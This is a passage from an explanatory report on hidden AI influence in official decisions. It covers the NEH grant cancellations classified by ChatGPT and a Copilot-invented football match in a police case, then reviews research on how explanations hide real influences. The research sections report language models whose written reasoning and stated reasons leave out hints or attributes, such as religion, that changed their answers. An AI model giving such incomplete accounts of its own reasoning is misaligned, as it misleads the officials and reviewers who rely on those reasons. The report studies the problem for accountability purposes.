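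Knowing this probably wouldn't have saved the grants. In the same email, McDonald told Fox that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. The day before, Fox had written to him that they were "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic to hurry him. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

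The cancellation letters went out between 1 and 3 April. McMahon reproduces one version, which mentions neither ChatGPT nor DEI. It told grantees that their grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and materially failed to comply with its terms, and that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". Yet neither DOGE nor NEH had found that particular grantees had broken their terms.

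DOGE staff drafted the letters, sent them from an email address outside NEH's official system, and typed McDonald's signature. He had allowed them to use his name, which McMahon called "a fig leaf". A grantee would have assumed that the acting chairman had judged the grant against the agency's priorities. The letters therefore misrepresented who had made the decision and on what grounds, and they did not mention the software.

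DOGE soon made the DEI motive public. On 20 May 2025, it posted a list of the cancelled grants and promised that future money would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". In that post, DOGE did not explain to grantees how their projects had been classified as DEI.

### From 27 documents to 3,700

Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and seven individual grantees followed on 12 May. In July, McMahon temporarily suspended the cancellations because she found that the plaintiffs were likely to win their free-speech claim. At that point she had no evidence about ChatGPT and little about DOGE's role, and she found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown they were likely to prove DOGE had acted without legal authority.

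The government then produced an administrative record of 27 documents, all from NEH. None identified the people who had selected the grants, the criteria they had used, or any software. If McMahon had reviewed the decision using only those documents, she could not have learned about the chatbot.

On 18 December, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add what was missing. The record contained "no contemporaneous explanation of how grants were selected for termination", although the case concerned about 1,400 grants. Clearinghouse's chronology of the case, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, says the missing material included a shared spreadsheet that had been the central tool for the review. On 22 December, McMahon overruled the government's objections to handing over material from DOGE and other agencies and to letting the plaintiffs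 question officials under oath. She also said she would not consider requests for more time.

In January 2026, the government produced about 3,700 more documents but withheld 96 as legally privileged. McMahon ordered it to hand those over. She found that messages between officials who were not lawyers were about coordination between agencies, not legal strategy, and that DOGE's lawyers had no authority to represent other agencies. The government asked her to reconsider, and she refused on 27 February.

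The new documents contained Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers, and the depositions showed how people had interpreted them. One documentary ChatGPT had labelled as DEI was about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans after the Civil War. The spreadsheet recorded the label, but only Fox could explain whether he had thought about it and agreed or just copied it. He testified that he agreed because the film was "focused on a singular race". Testimony also revealed that McDonald hadn't known about the chatbot. This would have been much harder to prove from documents, because the lack of a record doesn't show that nobody told him.

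Some of the messages that Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had sent on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, no longer existed. The scholarly associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for the loss. She refused because they had not shown that the missing messages had harmed their case, or that anyone had meant to deprive them of evidence. She wrote that the surviving record was "damning enough". She was harsher about the original 27 documents, finding that the government had not made a good-faith search and that the court had received false assurances that the record was complete.

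### What the judge decided

On 7 May 2026, McMahon gave judgment for the plaintiffs on three grounds:

1. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had penalised grantees for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their perceived association with the Biden administration.
2. They violated the equal protection component of the Fifth Amendment, because the government had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
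3. They were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond legal authority, because Congress had given DOGE no power to select or terminate NEH grants.

She declared the cancellations unlawful and without legal effect, told the government to rescind the letters, and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money immediately.

McMahon did not hold that officials are barred from using ChatGPT to review grants, or that they must disclose its use. She also made no ruling under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law courts usually apply when assessing an agency's reasons. She cited the Supreme Court's decision on contrived reasons only to explain why the government had to complete the record.

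The government had argued that any viewpoint discrimination in the classifications came from ChatGPT. In her ruling, McMahon answered that Fox had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She wrote that once officials adopt AI-generated classifications as part of their official actions, those classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

Evidence from discovery changed the result on the claim about DOGE's authority, which had looked weak the previous July. The emails between Fox and McDonald mattered more to that claim than ChatGPT did. The chatbot's written answers were important evidence on equal protection, because in hundreds of them the stated reason for the label was a project's focus on a race, a sex or another protected trait. An official who picked the same grants by instinct might have left no such explanation.

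The government appealed to the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, says on its page *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* that the court is considering the equal protection question. The scholarly associations have also appealed separately over the closing of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *federal judge rules to restore national endowment of the arts funding*.

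### The police case against the Maccabi fans

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. A Safety Advisory Group, whose members include the police and, in this case, local councillors, advises Birmingham City Council on the safety of such matches. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, describes how the police persuaded the group to keep the visiting fans away.

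The committee accepted that the match was risky. In early September, West Midlands Police received intelligence that some local people were calling on others to "arm themselves". The force still planned at first for Maccabi's fans to attend. The "tipping point" was its assessment of the violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. Dutch officials said that some Maccabi fans caused disorder at first, and that some local people then responded with antisemitic violence. West Midlands Police came to describe the visiting fans as an unusual danger to Muslim residents, which the Dutch police denied.

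On 7 October, officers told the advisory group about Amsterdam and warned of disorder from Maccabi's fans. The next day, the police commander for the match recommended in writing that the group review whether away supporters should attend. The group's chair wrote back on 9 October that there had been "challenge" to the idea and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale".

The commander replied by letter on 10 October, putting the number of Dutch police deployed at 2,000 and describing people being thrown into the river and disorder that was "well organised and targeted towards Muslim communities". The committee later learned that some of the questionable information in the letter came from an AI search.

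The group decided on 16 October to exclude the fans. The prime minister called this the wrong decision. After the government pressed for other options, the group met again on 24 October. The police brought a longer paper, dated 23 October, with more detail about Amsterdam and more false claims, some of them AI-generated. The paper also cited a match between West Ham United and Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place.

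Some of the force's errors did not come from Copilot. The paper claimed that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, a figure the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called a "professional assumption". The force also wrongly told the advisory group that it had heard concerns from Jewish community groups in Birmingham. Before the ban, it had consulted only the Community Security Trust, a Jewish security charity.

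Guildford defended several of the disputed claims as an accurate account of what the Dutch police had told officers on 1 October. An officer had taken handwritten notes of that conversation, but they were later destroyed. The Dutch police confirmed saying that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, but said they had in mind violence by both sides. Without the notes, the committee found it difficult to establish what else the Dutch had said. It did see confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from a Copilot query.

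### Three explanations for a match that never happened

The committee does not usually examine a police force's operational decisions. It made an exception because of the public interest in the ban and because the force's first written answers, on 21 November, left out the full risk assessment the committee had asked for. The committee then questioned senior officers in person.

On 1 December, members asked Guildford where the West Ham match had come from. He attributed it to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026, he told them that he had a note on the subject and that the force had traced the match to a Google search. He also said that the force did not use AI. On 12 January, he wrote to correct himself, saying that the source was Microsoft Copilot. He had learned this while the force was responding to a separate inquiry by the police inspectorate.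 He apologised and described his earlier answer as an "honestly held" belief based on advice.

The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that Guildford did not know about it when he gave evidence on 6 January. It therefore concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, but criticised "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity". Members had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier, and by 6 January somebody had disclosed the use of Copilot within the force. Guildford had left his post by the time the committee reported on 22 February.

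The inspectorate's interim report, published on 14 January, concluded that "confirmation bias" had influenced the force's recommendation, and the committee agreed. The police had emphasised evidence that Maccabi's fans were dangerous and played down evidence of threats against them. The invented match supported what officers already believed, which may explain why nobody caught it, even though a quick look at West Ham's past fixtures would have exposed it.

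On 19 January 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct, which investigates serious allegations against the police in England and Wales, announced an investigation into the conduct of the officers who gathered and presented the information. The investigation was still under way when the committee reported in February.

### What the chatbots contributed

Both cases meet two of the three conditions for origin laundering. The stated reasons appeared to be the work of officials, and the people reviewing them did not see the AI step. The third condition, that the AI output made a real difference to the conclusion, is harder to establish because people in both cases already favoured the result.

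DOGE was looking for Biden-era grants to cancel before Fox used ChatGPT. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list to keep, so a "yes" from ChatGPT ruled out keeping it. But a grant without the DEI label could still be cancelled. McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE had marked as DEI, which leaves roughly 400 others on the cancellation lists.

ChatGPT mainly supplied reasons for a policy that people had already chosen. McMahon wrote that DOGE cancelled the 1,057 grants on the basis of the DEI label alone, which would make ChatGPT decisive for any grant whose label depended on it. But she also found that DOGE treated all the grants in the case as suspect because they dated from the Biden years. She did not have to decide what would have happened to each grant without ChatGPT, and most would probably have been cancelled anyway. ChatGPT may have changed the outcome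 for some grants that NEH's staff had rated N/A, but nobody can tell which.

In Birmingham, the order of events suggests something similar. The police had made their preference clear by 9 October, when the chair asked for a better rationale, and the AI material appears in the reply. But the committee does not give the date of the Copilot query. If an officer ran the query before the meeting on 7 October, Copilot's account of Amsterdam could have helped the police form their preference as well as defend it.

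The AI claims also had a different role for the advisory group than for the police. For the police, the letter of 10 October may have contained only after-the-fact reasons, but it reached the group six days before the group decided and could have influenced undecided members. The invented match could not have influenced the decision on 16 October, because it appeared only in the later paper. The members also had other reasons to favour a ban, since the threat of violence was real and some councillors in the group had campaigned against the match. The committee could not conclude with any confidence that the decision was free of political influence.

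The two cases also differ in what the people presenting the reasons knew about their origin. Fox wrote the prompt himself and sent ChatGPT's rationales to McDonald without identifying their source, though McMahon did not find that he omitted it to deceive McDonald. Guildford repeated his force's claims to Parliament without knowing that a chatbot had produced some of them. The person who used Copilot knew, and it is not yet clear from the committee's report why that person's colleagues took so long to find out.

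### Who knew, and what made them tell

| | Humanities grants | Maccabi Tel Aviv fans |
|---|---|---|
| Knew about the chatbot | Fox, who wrote the prompt | Whoever made the Copilot query |
| Senior official who did not know | McDonald, the acting chairman | Guildford, the chief constable, until January 2026 |
| Surviving records | The prompt, the answers, spreadsheets and emails | The letter, the paper, recordings of meetings and confidential police evidence |
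| Lost records | Some Signal messages | Notes of the conversation with the Dutch police |
| What forced disclosure | Court orders for documents and testimony | Parliamentary questions and an inspectorate inquiry |
| Time until it came out | About nine months from the cancellation letters | About three months from the letter of 10 October |

In Birmingham, the committee had an obvious error to ask about, since anyone can check whether West Ham played Maccabi Tel Aviv. If Copilot had produced only true statements, or false ones that were harder to check, members might never have asked Guildford about AI. The humanities grantees had no such clue, because their letters contained none of ChatGPT's text. They found out because the court could order the government to produce its working files.

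Parliamentary questioning was faster than litigation, but on its own it produced two wrong answers. Guildford had not made the query and relied on what others told him, whereas the plaintiffs' lawyers in New York could question the man who had written the prompt and show him the spreadsheet. The committee's questions were still useful because, by 6 January, Guildford had told Parliament on the record that his force did not use AI, so he had to correct that statement publicly once the inspectorate's inquiry showed it was false.

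Exposing the AI's role also depended heavily on which records happened to survive. Fox kept his prompt and ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet because he needed them for his work, so he unintentionally made a rough provenance log (a later section considers what deliberate logs can show). If he had typed each question into a chat window and written down only "DEI", the plaintiffs would have had to rely on his memory.

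Few people affected by a hidden AI output could apply this much pressure, least of all a benefits claimant appealing alone over her rent. The grants were worth over $100 million, the plaintiffs included three national associations, and McMahon spent months overruling the government's objections. The Birmingham ban had drawn in the prime minister before the committee began its inquiry.

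## Computer tests of how easily any decision can be justified

Most people have to judge a decision by the reasons they are given, which would protect them if bad decisions were hard to defend. Zhou and Joachims (2022), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, tested this with a program that looked for a respectable reason for any decision, including random and racist ones, and usually found one.

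### A program that defends any decision

Zhou and Joachims used records that the news organisation ProPublica had collected on COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The records cover people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and show who reoffended within two years. After filtering, 6,172 people remained. The researchers used 4,937 of them as a reference group, standing in for public records of past cases, and the other 1,235 as test cases that needed a decision and a justification.

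Each justification compared people who shared certain features with everyone in the reference group. For example, it might say that people facing a felony charge who have two juvenile felony convictions are significantly less likely to reoffend. A justification had to meet three rules:

1. It was simple, using no more than two features (or three, in a variation).
2. It was verifiable. The program worked out a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of plausible values, for the group's reoffending rate and for the overall rate. It accepted the comparison only if the two ranges did not overlap.
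3. It was relevant. The defendant had the features, and the difference pointed the same way as the decision.

The program could use six fields: three tallies of juvenile offences, the number of prior convictions, the seriousness of the current charge and its description. It could not cite age, sex or race, because a justification based on them would look unethical or illegal.

Four decision systems then labelled every test case high or low risk. One used COMPAS's own labels. An "oracle" looked up who had reoffended, so it was always right. A random system assigned labels at random, and a deliberately racist one ranked defendants by race. The random and racist systems labelled the same share of people high risk as COMPAS did.

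| Decision system | Decisions the program could defend |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.5% |
| Oracle | 91.7% |
| Racist | 88.2% |
| Random | 83.2% |

In 846 of the 1,235 cases (68.5 per cent), the program had a usable justification for either label. Any decision system, however bad, could therefore defend at least that share of its decisions. The four systems differed only in the remaining 389 cases, where the evidence supported only one label. The oracle, which was always right, could defend just 104 more decisions than the random system. Allowing a third feature hardly changed the results.

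Zhou and Joachims assumed that a justification that met the three rules would satisfy defendants, but they did not ask any defendants. The rules are also lenient, since a group's rate only has to differ from the average. A large enough group that reoffends slightly more than average could justify a high-risk label.

### One defendant, two true statements

To illustrate the search, suppose a man with four prior convictions and no juvenile record is charged with driving with a suspended licence, a misdemeanour. Six fields give 6 single features and 15 pairs, so the program can compare each of 21 groups he belongs to with the average. The table shows four of these groups, with made-up figures.

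| Group | People | Reoffended | 95% interval | What it can defend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reference group | 4,937 | 45% | 44–46% | (the average) |
| No juvenile felonies | 4,750 | 44.5% | 43–46% | Nothing, too close to average |
| Four prior convictions | 250 | 58% | 52–64% | "High risk" |
| Suspended-licence charge, no juvenile misdemeanours | 250 | 32% | 26–38% | "Low risk" |
| Suspended-licence charge, four prior convictions | 20 | 45% | 23–68% | Nothing, too few people |

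A court that wants to detain him can say that people with four prior convictions reoffend significantly more often, and a court that wants to release him can say that people with his charge and no juvenile misdemeanours reoffend significantly less often. Both statements are true, and he could check either one. People with both his charge and four prior convictions resemble him more closely, but there are too few of them to settle the matter.

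Zhou and Joachims say their program exploits the multiple comparisons problem, which is that anyone who makes enough comparisons will find some that look significant by luck. If 21 independent comparisons each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or about 66 per cent. This figure is only a rough guide because the man's groups overlap, so his comparisons are not independent.

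But neither of his justifications depends on luck, because both differences remain statistically significant after a standard correction for 21 comparisons. He belongs to one group that reoffends more than average and another that reoffends less. Stricter statistics would remove some bad justifications, but the court could still choose between these two.

### Auditors who compare justifications

A defendant who sees only his own justification can't tell whether the court applies it to anyone else. In a second test, Zhou and Joachims supposed that auditors could see every case, decision and justification. The program now had to pick one justification for each defendant. Because of the audit, it looked for justifications that wouldn't conflict with other decisions.

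The most useful measure was sufficiency. If the program's justification for a high-risk label is four prior convictions, the auditor finds everyone with four prior convictions and calculates what share of them also received a high-risk label. Averaged over all the justifications, COMPAS scored 67 per cent, the oracle 66, the racist system 61 and the random system 49.

The racist system scored lower, but someone auditing a real court would have only one score, with nothing to compare it to. A score of 61 per cent could mean that the court is hiding its real criterion, or that a reason with only two features leaves out other legitimate considerations, which is why even the oracle scored only 66. Another measure, consistency, compared people who had received the same justification. When the program had to give everyone a justification, even one that contradicted the decision, COMPAS scored 90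 per cent and the racist system 89.

Zhou and Joachims concluded that no intuitive threshold separates bad faith from simplification. Their experiment did not include a program that tried to explain decisions honestly, so it can't show how well one would score. A threshold might exist for a particular kind of decision, but to find it, researchers would first have to measure honest explanations of such decisions. They still disagree about what to measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that any choice of measure needs justification, and that the justification depends partly on what the rules require an institution to disclose and why. Its worked example is the adverse action notice, which tells an applicant why a bank refused credit.

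The clearest sign of racism came when the researchers allowed race in the justifications. The table gives the sufficiency scores when the program could use up to three features.

| Decision system | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 67% | 69% |
| Oracle | 67% | 68% |
| Racist | 62% | 92% |
| Random | 50% | 50% |

Race explained the racist system's decisions far better than any permitted reason did. An auditor can run this comparison without any justification from the court, using only the case data and the decisions. But the data must include race, and Britain's benefits department had no data on race when it tested its fraud model for bias.

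### What language models leave out of their reasons

Zhou and Joachims' program could only choose among true statements about past cases. A language model can write a reason directly, as ChatGPT did for the "DEI Rationale" column in the humanities case. Many models also write a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An official might file this text as a record of how the model reached its conclusion.

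*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning often leaves out what produced its answer. In one example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly used stored patterns for adding numbers of about that size, but when asked, it described the school method of carrying digits. People also misreport their own reasoning, but an official who copies a model's explanation may unknowingly pass on a false account of how the answer was produced.

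In the usual test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is a poor guide to whether an account is complete.

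Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions. The hints, which all pointed to wrong answers, changed the model's answer in 10,276 runs. An AI judge found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 40 to 90 per cent. Models acknowledged the hint 79 per cent of the time when it was a leaked answer key, but only 36 per cent of the time when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before.

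These percentages depend heavily on the method. A different way of counting raised Young's average from 70 to 83 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 per cent, almost double its score in the Anthropic study, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can exaggerate the problem. The results are better evidence that omissions happen than of how often they would happen in an office.

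An office that saves only the model's final answer may lose more. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, examined 10,506 answers that followed a hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the final answer in 55 per cent of cases, in both in 32 per cent, and in neither in 12 per cent. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, used such words in its reasoning in 93 per cent of cases but in none of its 819 final answers.

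This resembles a refusal letter that leaves out a fraud score, except that the models had to select an answer and nobody had asked them to list their influences. Young also searched for keywords, some as common as "source" and "evaluation", which are more likely to appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning than in a short answer.

### The same debt, two loan decisions

Tests on applications for loans, jobs and university places are closer to official work. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on pairs of applications that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's sex or religion. The researchers looked for attributes that shifted decisions significantly but that the models cited as a reason in at most 30 per cent of the pairs with different outcomes.

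In one pair of loan applications, the finances were identical and only a sentence about religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other. When it refused, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, but when it approved, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion. As with the man's two justifications, the same finances could support either outcome, and here the model wrote the reasons itself.

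The model answered each version only once, so religion may not have caused the difference in this pair. The stronger evidence is that, across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the two decisions differed, its explanations cited religion only 12 per cent of the time. In the hiring test, five of the seven models favoured women, and their explanations usually didn't mention it. The effects were small, typically 3 to 5 points, and the loan and university applications were synthetic. But a reviewer reading one refusal at a time would have little chance of noticing these effects.

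Newer models also leave influences on their decisions out of their explanations. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions, but the models mentioned the framing in only 20 to 68 per cent of their explanations. A stated reason may also have had little effect on the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned an increased probability in more than 90 per cent of its explanations, although the increase changed only 30 per cent of its decisions.

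### Sources that disappear between AI agents

An AI system often does research in stages, with one model reading the sources and another writing the answer. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether the weakness of a source is still apparent after this process. It has 100 scenarios about invented subjects, such as the founding date of a town called Veramoor. In each, a model receives five web pages that support the same claim but can all be traced to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. Ninety-six scenarios also have a control version in which independent records support the claim.

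The laundering rate is the share of weak-origin scenarios in which the model presents the claim as established fact, without expressing doubt or identifying the weak origin. In these cases the model omits the weakness of a web source, whereas origin laundering hides the role of an AI system. But the error resembles that of a court that treats a witness's choice as independent of the face search that led to it.

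The 12 models in the main test fell into two groups. GPT-4o-mini laundered 96 of the 100 claims, GPT-4o 72 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29. OpenAI's o3 laundered 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 laundered 2, and GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 laundered none. The models with low rates still accepted 79 to 100 per cent of the well-supported claims, so they were not simply doubting everything.

Some models were relying on the wording of the original page, which often made clear that the claim was a guess. Jiao and colleagues rewrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations showed whether the pages shared an origin. Sonnet then presented 53 of 100 single-origin claims as established, and Haiku presented 68. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus treated shared and independent origins very differently.

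In another test, a model read the pages and wrote a short briefing, then answered the question from the briefing alone. The researchers also had the model label the source as weak or independent, and in some runs they attached that label to the briefing.

| Model | Weak sources it labelled correctly | Claims laundered from the briefing alone | Claims laundered with its own label attached |
|---|---|---|---|
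| GPT-4o-mini | 23 of 100 | 96 | 73 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 of 100 | 76 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 of 100 | 78 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 97 of 100 | 76 | 3 |

GPT-4o could recognise a weak source almost every time, but its briefings usually failed to convey the weakness. When Jiao and colleagues attached correct labels from Opus, none of the four models presented a weak claim as fact, and all still accepted every well-supported claim. The labels worked equally well as a fixed English sentence or a data field, so their success depended on no model rewriting them. The models also followed wrong labels, presenting 159 of 164 weak claims as fact when the sources were wrongly labelled independent.

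The worst results came from older or cheaper models, but GPT-5-mini, which is newer and also inexpensive, laundered none of the 100 claims. The pages also showed which page cited which, whereas real websites often copy without saying so. Jiao and colleagues say their data cannot show how common the problem is on the open web.

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe a related problem in software design. An agent may ask a second language model to assess a risk, and the software stores the reply "high risk" in the same way as a database entry, so later steps treat the second model's opinion as an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar recommend labelling each tool by whether it observes the world, calculates from observations or generates claims. Their argument is theoretical, without an experiment, and applies to software that doesn't make these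 distinctions. Their claim that better models cannot solve the problem is too strong for systems that keep the source visible, since some models in *LaunderBench* did use that information.

### From programs to officials

No officials took part in these tests. Zhou and Joachims' program was designed to defend every decision, whereas a benefits officer who finds nothing wrong with a file may pay the claim. The law also limits what counts as a reason. A tribunal would be unlikely to accept a refusal letter that said only that similar people often commit fraud. But an officer can stretch words such as "inconsistent" or "not credible" in ways the program could not. The 68.5 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how many cases officials could have decided either way, or how often they look for reasons to support a conclusion they have already reached.

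Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a hint and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can do this with an officer who has already seen a score of 0.87, because she can't judge the same file again as if she had never seen the score. An experiment that showed the score to some officers and hid it from others could measure its average effect, but not whether it led to a particular claimant's refusal.

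## Experiments and surveys on noticing and admitting AI influence

Reviewers can still ask an official whether an AI output influenced her. Her answer will reveal the influence only if she noticed it and is willing to admit it. That leaves three separate questions:

1. Did the AI output change her conclusion?
2. If it did, does she know?
3. If she knows, will she say so?

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that AI advice changes 100 refusals, and that the officers notice its effect in 40 of them and admit it in 10. Reviewers then hear nothing about the AI in 90 cases. In 30 of these, the officers know about the influence but don't disclose it. In the other 60, they haven't noticed it and could sincerely deny it. Researchers have mostly studied separately whether AI advice changes decisions, whether people notice its effect, and whether they admit it. They have studied students and online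 volunteers more often than officials.

### How often AI advice changes an answer

The most direct test is to record a person's answer before showing them the AI's, then see whether they change it. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed.

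Officials often see AI output before they form a view, as the benefits officer did with her score, so they have no earlier answer to compare with their final one. Researchers can study this by giving AI advice to some people and not others, then comparing the groups' averages. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

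In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. One group of 121 worked alone, and the other 238 people could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

| | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
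| Puzzles on which people consulted it | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Answers followed when consulted | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers 80 per cent of the time. The chatbot was only part of the cause, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach by themselves, and participants who worked alone got more than half the puzzles wrong.

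The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's effect. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles with faulty advice, and people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 per cent of them. If it had no effect on the others, faulty advice reduced the number of correct answers by 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 per 100 puzzles on which people consulted it. By the same calculation, good advice increased the number by about 46. The chatbot therefore changed many conclusions, often for the better, but people would have reached many of the same answers without it.

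Participants knew they had used a chatbot, but they were poor at telling when it had misled them. Access to it raised their average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, even though about half its answers were wrong. In a later experiment that recorded confidence after every puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was set to give wrong answers as when it was set to give right ones. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be correct.

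### Mistaken explanations of one's own choices

Long before chatbots, psychologists had evidence that people often can't say what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour as an outsider would, by thinking of a plausible cause.

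People will also defend choices they never made, an effect that Johansson, Hall and colleagues called choice blindness. In their 2005 experiment, 120 people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice with the photograph in hand. On some rounds, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred the wrong face, sometimes citing features that only that face had.

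The DOGE official who testified that he agreed with ChatGPT's label for a documentary may have been just as sincere, but his agreement is weak evidence of how he would have classified the film on his own.

These were quick choices with nothing at stake. An officer who has spent ninety minutes on a file can probably remember what she checked and found, but it is harder for her to know whether she would have checked the same things without the score.

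People can also be wrong about whether AI helps or hinders their work. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) cites a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks with AI assistance. They had expected it to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown itself may be out of date.

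### Opinions that shift while people write

Autocomplete can influence writers who, unlike people consulting a chatbot, haven't asked for advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people in the United States write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing tab. Hidden instructions told the model, GPT-3, to argue that social media is good when assisting one group and bad when assisting the other.

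Independent judges then classified the posts sentence by sentence. Compared with the control group, people with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On average, people with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without using a suggestion and took only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant, so they weren't simply letting it write for them. The effect was smaller but still present among people who spent four to six minutes on the post.

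The assistant had less effect on what people said they believed. In a survey after the writing task, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The two groups' average answers differed by 0.22 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). With the critical assistant, the difference was 0.19.

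Few participants noticed the assistant's slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already shared its view, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. About 34 per cent of those who shared its view and 20 per cent of those who disagreed thought the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

This is good evidence that people missed the slant, because the judges found that 86 per cent of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the intended side. It is weaker evidence that people missed a change in their own opinions, because the ten-point rise in favourable answers could have come entirely from participants who acknowledged the influence, and many of those who denied being influenced may have been right.

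A 2026 study by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. According to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools in the first of the study's two experiments. Those with an assistant that favoured testing ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than the control group. Yet most participants who used a biased assistant rejected the idea that it had influenced them. If the whole shift had come from the others, they would have had to move about a point or more on average, which is a lot for one short essay.

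The assistant also changed opinions more than a plain list of the same arguments did, so new information can't explain the whole effect. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. An office that logged only the AI text its staff accepted would therefore miss some of the influence.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, fracking or another disputed subject. Again, their opinions moved towards the assistant's side. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift.

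In both studies, the researchers deliberately slanted the assistants and measured opinions only shortly after the writing. Neither study shows how long the change lasts, or how much an ordinary assistant would shift an official's view of a case.

### Whether human review corrects algorithms

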